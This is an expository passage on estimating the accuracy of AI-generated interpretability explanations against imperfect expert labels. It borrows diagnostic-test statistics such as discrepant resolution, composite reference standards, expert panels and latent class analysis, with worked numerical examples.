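HLE-Physics comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions that experts wrote in many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, including the questions that models had apparently answered correctly. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, and published them with notes on the kind of expertise each one needs.

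Seven models gained 8 to 12 points on the full exam and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the problem or answer had changed. The full-exam gains are smaller than GPT-5.6-Sol's 31-point gain on HLE-Physics, but the two studies used different models and subjects, so the difference does not measure the effect of reviewing only rejected questions.

Zhai and colleagues used models to look for faults. Several models attempted each question eight times, and if they consistently failed to match the reference answer, this could prompt another expert review. But the researchers did not treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer was right. They accepted a question only if there was positive evidence from experts.

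The repair stage is more open to criticism. Models proposed corrected answers after reading earlier model responses, and experts then chose or combined the proposals. If an expert accepted a plausible but wrong proposal, the new answer key would favor models that make the same mistake. The experts also had independent proposals from two human teams, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

The clearest discussion of the problem in AI research is in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025), which covers a simpler task. Language models decided whether a sentence was an argument for a position, an argument against it, or no argument. On 200 sentences about the minimum wage, GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels 31 times and o3-mini 35 times.

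The researchers reviewed all of these sentences and concluded that the human label was wrong and the model right in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 disagreements and 10 of o3-mini's 35. In a few more cases, both were wrong and the third option was correct. Counting the 13 and the 10 as correct would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91% and o3-mini's from 82.5% to 87.5%.

Pietroń and colleagues call these higher figures premature because they had not checked the sentences on which the models and the labels agreed. They suspect that shared mistakes are rare, since those sentences are probably easier, but they do not base any figure on that guess. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 169 sentences. If 5% of those labels were wrong, its real accuracy would be about 87%. If 13 were wrong, or just under 8%, its real accuracy would be 84.5%, the same as its original score.

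The doubtful circuit labels described earlier, for head (2,6) and the "value fetcher" group, were also discovered because an AI agent disagreed with them. If an evaluator corrected only those labels, the agent's score could rise, but nobody would know how often it had received credit for repeating an expert's mistake elsewhere in the answer key.

### Sampling the agreements as well

The remedy is to have the arbiter also check a random sample of the agreements, since they are usually the large majority of claims and checking them all would be impractical. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list several modified versions of discrepant analysis that work this way. The FDA describes two acceptable designs: applying a reference standard to a random sample of all cases, or to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

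Hawkins and colleagues give the calculations for a general version. The evaluator sorts the claims into the four cells of the two-by-two table and draws a random sample from each. The arbiter checks the sampled claims, and the evaluator uses the results to estimate how many claims in the whole cell are true. Let $N$ be the number of claims in a cell and $r$ the share of its sampled claims that turn out to be true. Number the cells as follows:

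- cell 1: the system and the experts both call the claim true;
- cell 2: only the system calls it true;
- cell 3: only the experts call it true;
- cell 4: both call it false.

Then

$$\mathrm{Se} = \frac{N_1r_1 + N_2r_2}{N_1r_1 + N_2r_2 + N_3r_3 + N_4r_4}$$

$$\mathrm{Sp} = \frac{N_3(1-r_3) + N_4(1-r_4)}{N_1(1-r_1) + N_2(1-r_2) + N_3(1-r_3) + N_4(1-r_4)}$$

The numerators of these two fractions are the numbers of claims the system judged correctly. Adding them and dividing by the total number of claims gives the system's accuracy. This method doesn't require the system's errors to be independent of the experts', which is a major advantage over the correction formulas in the previous section.

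Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with 3,000 invented medical cases. A perfect arbiter checks 200 from each cell:

| Index test | Reference test | Cases | Positive among the 200 checked | Estimated positives in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |
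| **Total** | | **3,000** | | **2,040** |

Measured against the reference test, the index test's sensitivity is 1,800/2,000, or 90%. The sampled checks give (1,710 + 240)/2,040, or 95.6%. Discrepant resolution would have given 98.6%, because it treats all 1,800 joint positives as real and ignores the 60 infections that both tests missed.

With the same data, specificity is 53% when the arbiter samples all four cells, compared with 40% originally and 61% under discrepant resolution. In this example, the resolved figures are closer to the truth than the original ones, but still off by three points for sensitivity and eight for specificity.

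With 800 checks, the sampled estimate of sensitivity has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 points. According to Hawkins and colleagues, using the arbiter alone on a random sample of cases would take about 1,450 checks to be as precise. The sampled estimate needs fewer checks because the first two tests have already sorted the cases into fairly uniform groups.

Weighting by cell size is essential. Pooling the 800 checked cases would give the 400 joint negatives as much influence as the 1,800 joint positives. The estimated sensitivity would then be 270/330, or 82%, which is further from the truth than the original 90%.

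### How many claims to check

The system that copies the experts never disagrees with them, so the two disagreement cells are empty and all the checks go to agreements. If the arbiter checks 100 agreements at random, it will find about 12 wrong, which puts the system's accuracy at 88%, give or take about 6 points. Discrepant resolution had put it at 100%. A hundred checks are therefore enough to expose a system that only repeats the experts, but not to measure its accuracy precisely.

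For the 95% system, 50 checks per cell would estimate its accuracy to within about 1.6 points. A plain random sample of 200 claims would have a margin of about 2.7 points. If the evaluator has a rough idea of the results beforehand, a standard rule from survey sampling says to divide the checks in proportion to

$$N\sqrt{r(1-r)}$$

This gives more checks to large cells and to cells that mix true and false claims. In the example, the agreement cells are large but uniform, while the disagreement cells are small but mixed. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best division of 200 checks is 56 for each cell where the experts say "true" and 44 for each of the others. Equal samples are therefore a reasonable choice when the evaluator knows little in advance.

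Small samples of agreements often contain no mistakes, even when the full set has some. If a random sample of $n$ agreements has no errors, the error rate among all the agreements could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For example, if an evaluator checks 50 of 516 agreements and finds no mistakes, the full set could still contain as many as about 31. The evaluator should report that limit rather than assume there are none.

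Suppose the evaluator instead checks all 158 disagreements and 200 of the 842 agreements, and finds no shared mistakes. The agreements could still contain up to about 13 shared mistakes, so the system's accuracy is between about 94.3% and 95.6%. This range is narrow enough for most purposes, and finding it takes 358 checks instead of 1,000.

If several systems will take the same test, the evaluator can draw one random sample of claims to re-check before running any of them. The arbiter's verdict on a claim does not depend on which system is being tested, so the evaluator can use the same checks for every system. This is less precise for each system than sampling from its own four cells. But no system influences which answers are re-checked, so the sample cannot favor any of them the way a key corrected from one system's disagreements does.

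Sampling is necessary only when checking every claim is impractical. If an automated experiment can reliably test a claim in a few seconds, the evaluator should run it on every claim and use the results as the reference. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about medical tests, noting that if the arbiter were practical for everyone, it would already be the reference standard.

### Keeping the arbiter blind

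A random sample does not help much if the arbiter knows who gave which answer. Experts may defend their own published label, and a reviewer who has just read a persuasive explanation may look for reasons to accept it. The arbiter should therefore see only the claim, in neutral wording, without the system's verdict, the experts' verdict or the reasoning behind either.

The arbiter should also not know which cell a claim comes from. People may examine a claim more carefully if they know it is disputed than if they know everyone agrees on it, and so miss shared mistakes. The simplest precaution is to mix claims from all four cells in random order and have someone else keep the list of where they came from. This requires sampling agreements too, because an arbiter who receives only disagreements and knows one side's answer can infer the other's.

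Physicists in the CMT-Benchmark and CritPt audits were told to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. This is a useful partial measure when full blinding isn't practical, because reviewers form an opinion before seeing anyone else's. But only one physicist reviewed each problem, so nobody can measure how consistent the reviews were.

Experiments also need a safeguard like blinding. A researcher who expects an attention head to copy names may stop after one test if it shows copying, but run three more if it doesn't. The evaluator should decide in advance which tests to run on each kind of claim, and run the same tests whether the claim is agreed or disputed.

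### When the arbiter makes mistakes

Sampling from all four cells gives an unbiased result only if the arbiter is right. Suppose the arbiter is wrong about 5% of claims, independently of the system and the experts. Among the 842 agreements in the running example, it would report about 48 shared mistakes when there are six. The system's estimated accuracy would be 90.5% instead of 95%. With a 1% arbiter error rate, the estimate would be 94.1%. Checking more claims doesn't remove this bias, so an arbiter that is no more accurate than the system can't measure the system's accuracy correctly without a further correction.

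An evaluator who repeats the checks whose verdicts contradict both the system and the experts should also repeat either all the other checks or a random sample of them. Repeating only the surprising ones is discrepant resolution again, this time applied to the checks themselves.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that most real applications have no perfect arbiter. They still recommend sampling from all four cells, but say it is less clear how to use the results without one. They suggest either a voting rule that combines several reference tests or a statistical model that treats the true answer as unknown.

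## Combining several imperfect references by a fixed rule

An evaluator with no perfect reference can run several imperfect checks on every claim and combine the results by a rule chosen beforehand. Medical statisticians call this a *composite reference standard*. Some chlamydia researchers were already using one when Alonzo and Pepe (1998) worked out its statistics in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* and proposed it as a replacement for discrepant resolution. They required that the rule not use the result of the test under evaluation.

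With a composite reference, the reference answer to a claim is the same whichever system the evaluator is scoring. Discrepant resolution lacks this independence because the new test helps decide which samples are checked again.

Alonzo and Pepe compared the methods on samples from 324 people at clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay, which detects the bacterium's proteins. The references were culture and a DNA test, and the composite counted a person as infected if either was positive.

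| Reference | Sensitivity of the new test | Specificity of the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 20/23 = 87.0% | 294/301 = 97.7% |
| Discrepant resolution | 24/26 = 92.3% | 295/298 = 99.0% |
| Composite | 24/29 = 82.8% | 292/295 = 99.0% |

The composite rule counts three more people as infected than discrepant resolution does. Culture and the new test both missed two of them, so discrepant resolution never re-tested them. The third had a positive culture but a negative DNA test, and the composite rule still counts such people as infected. With so few infections, each of these sensitivities is uncertain by ten points or more. The result also depends heavily on the 294 people who were negative on both culture and the new test. If the DNA test had found nine infections among them instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 67%.

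The composite needed 301 DNA tests, and discrepant resolution needed ten. Re-testing only a random half of the double negatives would reduce the number of tests, but in Alonzo and Pepe's data it would have made the standard error of the sensitivity 15% larger.

### Two checks on the running example

In the running example, 600 of 1,000 claims are true, and the experts have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. Suppose the evaluator adds a second check with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and the experts, the second check and the system make mistakes independently of one another.

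The *either rule* counts a claim as true if at least one check supports it. It misses a true claim only when both checks miss it, so its sensitivity is 1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.98. It rejects a false claim only when both checks reject it, so its specificity is 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. The *both rule* counts a claim as true only if both checks support it. Its sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and its specificity is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.99.

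The table shows how the 95% system would score against each reference.

| Reference | Accuracy of the reference | System's agreement rate | System's apparent sensitivity | System's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 88.0% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Second check alone | 86.0% | 82.4% | 91.4% | 73.4% |
| Either rule | 91.1% | 87.0% | 84.6% | 91.8% |
| Both rule | 82.9% | 79.6% | 94.4% | 68.2% |

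The either rule improves on the experts, and the both rule is worse than each check alone. But the both rule gives almost exactly the right sensitivity. Nearly every claim that passes both checks is true, so those claims are a good sample for measuring how often the system recognizes true ones. The either rule gives the better specificity, because nearly every claim that both checks reject is false. An evaluator could therefore declare in advance that they will take sensitivity from the both rule and specificity from the either rule. This works less well if the claims that both checks get right are also easy for the system.

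Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013) show the same pattern in a medical example in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*. They scored a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection, against culture and microscopy, using invented results for 100 patients. The test had 89% sensitivity and 98% specificity under the either rule, and 96% sensitivity and 80% specificity under the both rule.

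As they advise, the evaluator should fix the rule in advance, like the pass marks. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system accepts claims readily (sensitivity 0.99, specificity 0.80) and another is cautious (0.85 and 0.99). Their real accuracies are 91.4% and 90.6%. The first system leads 85.6% to 82.2% under the "either" rule, but the second leads 78.5% to 74.8% under the "both" rule.

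Naaktgeboren and colleagues also recommend reporting the new test's results for every combination of component results, so that readers can apply a different rule. Under the either rule, the evaluator could skip the second check on the 600 claims that the experts accept, because its result cannot change the reference answer. But then nobody could work out the score under the both rule. If the second check requires few resources, it is better to run it on every claim.

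### Keeping the system out of the rule

*Incorporation bias* arises when the result of the test being evaluated helps determine the reference answer. Fisman, Greer and colleagues (2009), in *Of gastro and the gold standard*, evaluated three tests for norovirus on 189 stool samples. For their composite reference, they counted a sample as infected if electron microscopy was positive, or if both an immunoassay and a DNA-type test were positive. They scored all three tests against this composite.

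The rule guaranteed microscopy a specificity of 100%, because any sample that was positive under the microscope counted as infected and so could not be a false positive. The immunoassay's measured sensitivity was 97%. When it missed an infection, the sample counted as infected only if the microscope detected the virus, and the microscope detects only about one infection in five. Most of the immunoassay's misses were therefore left out of the sensitivity calculation. A latent class model, the method covered in the next section, estimated the immunoassay's sensitivity at 86%.

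In the running example, suppose the system gets a vote alongside the experts and the second check, and the majority decides. The 95% system would score 94.8%, which looks fine, but a system that flips coins would score 61.5%. The effect is much worse under the either rule, where a system that called all 1,000 claims true would make every reference answer "true" and score 100%.

The system being scored can influence the reference indirectly, even though few evaluators would openly give it a vote. An expert may revise a label after reading the system's explanation, or an earlier version of the same AI may have helped write the answer key. Medicine has a similar problem with tests that have become part of standard practice. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016) used simulations to study a protein test for Creutzfeldt–Jakob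 disease, a fatal brain disease. Doctors use that test as one of the criteria for diagnosing the disease, so researchers who reassess it against those criteria are partly comparing it with itself.

### When more checks make the reference worse

*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) showed algebraically that adding more checks under the either rule often fails to improve the reference. Each added check finds some true cases that the others missed, but it also adds its own false positives. The composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's. Hadgu, who had started the dispute over discrepant resolution, co-wrote the paper, so the proposed replacement did not satisfy him either.

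In the running example, adding one check to the experts raises the reference's accuracy from 88.0% to 91.1%. If the evaluator keeps adding independent checks of the same quality under the either rule, the accuracy falls to 90.4%, then 89.1%, then 87.7%, which is lower than with the experts alone. It falls because few true claims are left to find after the first addition, while false positives keep accumulating.

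A different rule can make better use of the same checks. With the experts and two such checks, the possibilities are:

| A claim counts as true if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy of the reference | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports it | 0.996 | 0.767 | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| At least two support it | 0.928 | 0.983 | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| All three support it | 0.576 | 1.000 | 74.5% | 72.1% |

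The majority rule does best here because a single mistake cannot decide the outcome, but this depends on the checks making different mistakes. If the third check always gave the same result as the second, the two would always outvote the experts, and the reference's accuracy would drop to 86%.

Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018) add in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* that a composite does not remove the effect of prevalence on a test's scores. Prevalence can also change which rule is best. If only 30% of the claims in the running example are true, the either rule's accuracy falls from 91.1% to 85.9% and the both rule's rises from 82.9% to 91.1%. The either rule is more accurate than the both rule only when more than about 42% of the claims are true.

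Dendukuri and colleagues attribute these problems to the information a composite discards. In one study of children with suspected tuberculosis, a child counted as a case if culture, microscopy, a chest X-ray or a skin test was positive. A child with only a positive skin test therefore counted the same as one who was positive on all four. Dendukuri and colleagues recommend estimating each patient's probability of disease instead, which requires a latent class model.

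*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) still favors composites, but its example shows the danger. The example assumes that 20% of patients have typhoid, that a new test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that blood culture never gives a false positive but finds only half the cases. The composite requires a fever plus a positive result on either blood culture or a second test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

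| Reference | New test's apparent sensitivity | New test's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Blood culture alone | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Composite, independent errors | 52.5% | 85.2% |
| Composite, new test strongly correlated with the second test | 75.4% | 92.6% |

Of 1,000 patients, the composite labels 244 as having typhoid, but 96 of those do not have it. The new test correctly gives a negative result for most of those 96, and the composite counts these results as errors. The composite finds more real cases than blood culture but classifies fewer patients correctly overall (85% against 90%).

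Storey and colleagues point out that the last row is closest to the truth. But it is close only because two errors happen to offset each other. The new test repeats many of the second test's mistakes, which raises its score by about as much as the composite's false positives lower it. An evaluator who didn't know the real accuracy could not tell this result from a sound one.

They argue for composites mainly because a shared one would let researchers compare tests, although differences in prevalence would still get in the way. They found 21 typhoid studies that used a composite, and no two used the same one. In some fields, composites make little difference. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Serum Antibody, Urine Antibody, and Stool Antigen Tests*, a meta-analysis of tests for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, found a pooled sensitivity for current infection of 91.6% in studies with a composite and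 92.3% in studies with a single reference.

### Choosing a rule for claims about a model

For an explanation of an attention head, the obvious components to combine are the expert label, the head's attention pattern and the result of patching. The best rule for combining them depends on what the claim means and which mistakes each check tends to make.

| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable reference |
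|---|---|---|
| Where a head attends | "It attends most to the recipient's name" | The attention pattern alone |
| What a head does | "It copies the recipient's name to the output" | Attention and patching must both support it |
| Whether a head contributes | "It helps the model name the recipient" | Either of two removals: the head alone, or the head with its backups already disabled |
| What a head does everywhere | "It attends to the previous token in any text" | The claim must pass on every kind of text tested |

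If one measurement settles a claim, as in the first row, a vote can only add errors. A claim about function needs more than one check, because a head can attend to a name without using it, and patching can change the output for some other reason. Either check alone would accept false claims, so the rule should require a claim to pass both.

Claims that a head contributes are the opposite case. Removing a head may have no effect because other heads take over, so a negative result, like a negative culture, is weak evidence that the head doesn't contribute. A clear drop in performance is much stronger evidence, so one is enough to count the head as contributing.

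The combining rule greatly affects how many of the 40 "value fetcher" heads deserve the label. With pass marks of one half on the attention and logit-lens tests, at most 12 heads deserve it if they must pass both tests, and at least 35 do if passing either is enough.

The expert label is the hardest component to fit into the rule. Experts have usually inferred it from attention patterns and patching, so treating it as a third vote may count the same evidence twice. One option is to weight the checks differently. Naaktgeboren and colleagues describe a study that did this to determine whether patients were taking a tuberculosis drug. A positive urine test counted for two points, and hospital records, direct observation and the patient's own report counted for one each. Patients needed at least three points to be classified as taking the drug.

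For a claim about function, patching could likewise be worth two points, and attention and the expert label one point each, with the claim needing three points. The label could then make up for an unclear attention pattern but not for a failed patching test. Whatever the weights, the evaluator should run the measurements on new prompts, because the system probably used the same kinds of experiment to reach its explanation.

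The either rule can produce many false alarms in audits for hidden behaviors. Many of these behaviors appear only under specific conditions, so an evaluator might count a behavior as present if any of 20 tests detects it. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, a model without the behavior has a 64% chance of being flagged by at least one test. Requiring three positive tests lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, but it would miss behaviors that only one or two of the tests can detect.

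### Panels of experts

Instead of applying a fixed rule, several experts can look at all the evidence and decide case by case. This lets them interpret each result in context. For example, they might discount a negative patching result when they know that the circuit has backup heads. But nobody else can reproduce their decision by applying a rule.

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that used panels. Nearly half of the panels whose size was reported had only two members, and the largest had nine. In 51 studies the panel decided together in a meeting, and in 17 the researchers combined individual verdicts. Bertens and colleagues found no good evidence on which method works better. Discussion can correct a mistake, but a persuasive member who is wrong can also mislead the others.

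Most of the studies described their panels' methods too vaguely for anyone to repeat them. Of the 81 studies, 67 left out key information about these methods, and only 29 explained how the panel handled disagreements. The studies sometimes used "consensus" to mean agreement after discussion and sometimes just to mean a panel.

Individual verdicts recorded before discussion are more useful for scoring AI explanations, because they show how much the experts disagree. If three experts had the running example's error rates and made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right on 95.9% of claims, compared with 88% for one expert. The gain will probably be smaller for researchers who learned from the same papers, because they may share the same mistakes.

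Panels are also open to incorporation bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) says that panel members must not know the result of the test under evaluation. Of the 53 studies in the earlier review that addressed this, 23 withheld that result from the panel and 21 gave the panel all the available data.

Without the result, the panel may lack the best evidence. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise called staged unblinding, in which the panel decides once without the result and again after seeing it. An evaluator could score an interpretability agent against the panel's first verdicts and report how many changed after it saw the result. If the agent ran a decisive experiment, someone else can repeat it and give the panel the raw measurements without the agent's interpretation.

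### Pooling many unreliable raters

Some evaluations use crowds of paid raters instead of experts. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, using explanations of single neurons in image-recognition networks, such as that a neuron responds to lizards. To test that explanation, raters label which images contain lizards, and the evaluator measures how well their labels correlate with the neuron's activity across all images, not only the ones that activate it most.

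In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, nine raters labeled each of 300 images for five neurons, and 13% of individual ratings were wrong, meaning they differed from the image collection's own labels. The concepts were deliberately clear, so vaguer explanations would probably produce more errors.

An error rate of 13% is disastrous for rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard and raters make their mistakes independently:

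| Rule | Lizards correctly labeled | Other images labeled as lizards |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 87 | 1,287 |
| Majority of three raters | 95 | 458 |
| All three raters agree | 66 | 22 |

Even the majority verdict is wrong for most of the images it labels as lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore replace the vote with a probability. If $k$ of $m$ raters say that the concept is present, each rater has an error rate of $\eta$, and the concept has a prior probability of $\beta$, then Bayes' rule gives

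$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With a prior of 1%, three yes votes out of three give a probability of 75%, but two out of three give only 6%. A majority vote would count both as a definite yes. In the final version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, calculating probabilities this way cut the ratings needed per image to about a third. Together with a better way of choosing which images to show, it made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

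Oikarinen and colleagues also tested a prior from SigLIP, an AI model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text. But SigLIP also supplied the training labels for one version of Linear Explanations, the explanation method that did best in their comparison. If an evaluator used SigLIP's prior to score that version, SigLIP's mistakes would affect both the explanation and the reference answer. A fixed prior avoids this, but the evaluator still needs the raters' error rate, which Oikarinen and colleagues could measure only because their images already had labels.

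## Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference: latent class analysis

Oikarinen and colleagues could turn crowd votes into probabilities because they knew how often their raters were wrong. Nobody knows that error rate for the experts who label attention heads. With latent class analysis, an evaluator can try to estimate it from raters' verdicts alone. The evaluator collects verdicts on the same claims from several raters, such as the experts, the system under test and another check. The evaluator treats the truth of each claim as unknown, with no rater as the reference, and looks for the error rates that best explain how often the raters agree and disagree.

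### The model

The model uses the share π of claims that are true and each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and it assumes conditional independence. Any pattern of answers can then arise in two ways, from a true claim or from a false one, and its probability is the sum of the two. For the experts and the system both saying "true", it is

$$P(\text{both say true}) = \pi\,\mathrm{Se}_R\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{Sp}_R)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

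If a rater says "false", Se becomes 1 − Se and 1 − Sp becomes Sp for that rater. Each extra rater adds a factor to both products. In the running example, the formula gives 0.516, which matches the 516 claims that both raters call true.

Earlier sections used known error rates to work out the table of answers. Latent class analysis starts with the table and estimates the error rates, which is not always possible.

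### Why two raters and one set of claims are not enough

With two raters and one set of claims, there are five unknowns: the share of true claims and two error rates for each rater. The table has four counts, but they must add up to 1,000, so only three of them are free. Many different sets of error rates therefore fit the same table. These four all reproduce the running example's counts of 516, 84, 74 and 326, apart from rounding:

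| Possible explanation | True claims | Experts' sensitivity and specificity | System's sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts are never wrong | 600 | 100% and 100% | 86.0% and 81.5% |
| The experts are better | 600 | 96% and 94% | 89% and 86% |
| The system is better (the real case) | 600 | 90% and 85% | 95% and 95% |
| The system is never wrong | 590 | 87.5% and 79.5% | 100% and 100% |

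More claims of the same kind would not help, because all four explanations predict the same proportions. The evaluator needs either another rater or another set of claims with a different share of true ones. Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, give the counting rule. With $R$ raters and $S$ sets of claims, there are at least as many free counts as unknowns when

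$$S \ge \frac{R}{2^{R-1}-1}$$

| Raters | Sets of claims | Unknowns | Free counts | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 | Yes, with 2 to spare |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 | Yes, with 6 to spare |

The model is identifiable only if there are enough counts, but having enough does not guarantee it. For example, if two sets have the same share of true claims, the second table only repeats the proportions of the first.

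### Solving the case with two sets

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests applied in two populations are enough if the disease is more common in one of them. To see how this works, call the running example Set A and add a Set B of 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true. The evaluator sees only these counts:

| Experts say | System says | Set A | Set B |
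|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 516 | 177 |
| True | False | 84 | 123 |
| False | True | 74 | 53 |
| False | False | 326 | 647 |

$J_R$ is the experts' Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), $J$ is the system's, and $d$ is the unknown difference in the share of true claims between the two sets.

1. **Compare how often each rater says "true" in the two sets.** The experts go from 60% in Set A to 30% in Set B, and the system goes from 59% to 23%. A rater's share of "true" answers changes by $d$ times that rater's index, so $J_R\,d$ = 0.30 and $J\,d$ = 0.36. Multiplying these gives $J_R\,J\,d^2$ = 0.108.
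2. **Measure how much the raters agree beyond chance.** If their answers in Set A were unrelated, both would say "true" on 0.60 × 0.59 = 35.4% of claims. They do so on 51.6%, an excess of 0.162. In Set B the excess is 0.177 − 0.30 × 0.23 = 0.108. Under the model, only the truth connects the two raters, and the excess in each set equals $\pi(1-\pi)\,J_R\,J$.
3. **Divide the results of step 2 by the result of step 1.** The unknown indices cancel, leaving

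$$\pi_A(1-\pi_A) = 1.5\,d^2 \qquad \pi_B(1-\pi_B) = d^2 \qquad d = \pi_A - \pi_B$$

These equations hold for $\pi_A$ = 0.6 and $\pi_B$ = 0.2, so $d$ is 0.4. The experts' index is then 0.30/0.4 = 0.75, and the system's is 0.36/0.4 = 0.90.

The last step separates sensitivity from specificity. The experts call 60% of Set A true. This share equals their false positive rate plus the prevalence times their index, which is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Their false positive rate is therefore 0.15, which gives a specificity of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90. The same calculation for the system gives 0.95 and 0.95. These rates reproduce both tables. In Set B, for instance, both raters should say "true" on 200 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 171 true claims and 800 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 6 false ones, 177 in total.

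Set B also shows why the rival explanations fail. If the experts were the better rater, with the rates of 96% and 94% that fit Set A, their 300 "true" answers in Set B would mean that about 267 claims are true. But the system's 230 "true" answers, with rates of 89% and 86%, would mean that only 120 are, so the two estimates contradict each other.

A third rater can take the place of Set B. The second check from the previous section has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and it labels 500 claims in Set A true. The system and the second check both label 457 claims true, 162 more than expected by chance. The experts and the second check both label 435 true, 135 more than expected by chance. The ratio 162/135 = 1.2 equals the ratio of the system's index to the experts' (0.90/0.75), so the better rater is the one whose agreement with an independent third rater exceeds chance by more.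 The number of claims that all three label true gives the last equation.

### The mirror-image solution

The equations above have another solution, with $\pi_A$ = 0.4 and $\pi_B$ = 0.8, in which the true and false labels are swapped for every claim. The experts then have a sensitivity of 0.15 and a specificity of 0.10, the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.05, and the tables are exactly the same. The model only sorts claims into two groups, and the data cannot determine which group contains the true claims.

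In general, the mirror image replaces sensitivity with 1 − Sp and specificity with 1 − Se. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (Kadane, 2026) gives them as 1 − Se and 1 − Sp instead, which fits the data only when a rater's two rates are equal. For the experts in Set A, that version would predict 550 "true" answers instead of 600.

Evaluators normally choose between the two solutions by assuming that the raters do better than chance. Kadane says this is a judgment about the raters that the data cannot support or contradict. The assumption is safe for experts, but less so for a weak language model on a hard task.

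### The assumptions

de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, list three assumptions behind the two-set method. The share of true cases must differ between the sets, each rater must be equally accurate in both sets, and the raters' mistakes must be independent once the truth is known. The next section covers what happens when the raters share mistakes.

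Equal accuracy is easy to violate when scoring explanations. An evaluator might create Set B by adding invented false claims, and the experts might find these easier to reject than ordinary ones. Suppose the experts' specificity is 0.95 in Set B and everything else stays the same. The counts in Set B become 173, 47, 57 and 723, and the method returns these estimates:

| | Real sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | Real specificity | Estimated specificity |
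|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 90% | 85% in Set A, 95% in Set B | 97% |
| System | 95% | 87% | 95% | 95% |

The experts now appear better than the system on both measures. The estimates still reproduce both tables exactly, so the evaluator gets no warning. With six unknowns and six free counts, no information is left to test the assumptions. A third set of claims would leave two spare counts, so a poor fit could then show that an assumption is wrong.

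The choice of sets therefore matters. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Pereira, Louzada and colleagues, 2012) relays the advice to divide the cases differently if equal accuracy is doubtful. For explanations, dividing claims by circuit is probably safer than dividing them into real and invented ones, though experts may have studied some circuits more carefully than others. De Bronsvoort and colleagues checked the assumption of equal accuracy by fitting their model separately in two regions of Cameroon, and got similar error rates in both.

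### Expectation-maximization

Real counts vary by chance, so the equations rarely have a neat solution, and with spare counts they usually have no exact solution at all. The evaluator then looks for the values that make the observed counts most probable, known as the maximum likelihood estimates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to find them when several people record facts about patients and nobody knows the right answers. Their method, expectation-maximization (EM), repeats two steps:

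1. Guess the share of true claims and every rater's error rates.
2. Use the current guesses and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each claim is true, given the answers it received (the expectation step).
3. Recalculate the error rates as if these probabilities were fractions of claims (the maximization step). A claim with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a true claim and 0.3 of a false one.
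4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For Sets A and B, suppose the evaluator starts by guessing that half the claims in each set are true and that all error rates are 20%. A claim that both raters call true then has a 94% probability of being true, and a disputed claim has a 50% probability. The evaluator recounts the claims using these probabilities to get the next row of the table, then repeats the process for each later row.

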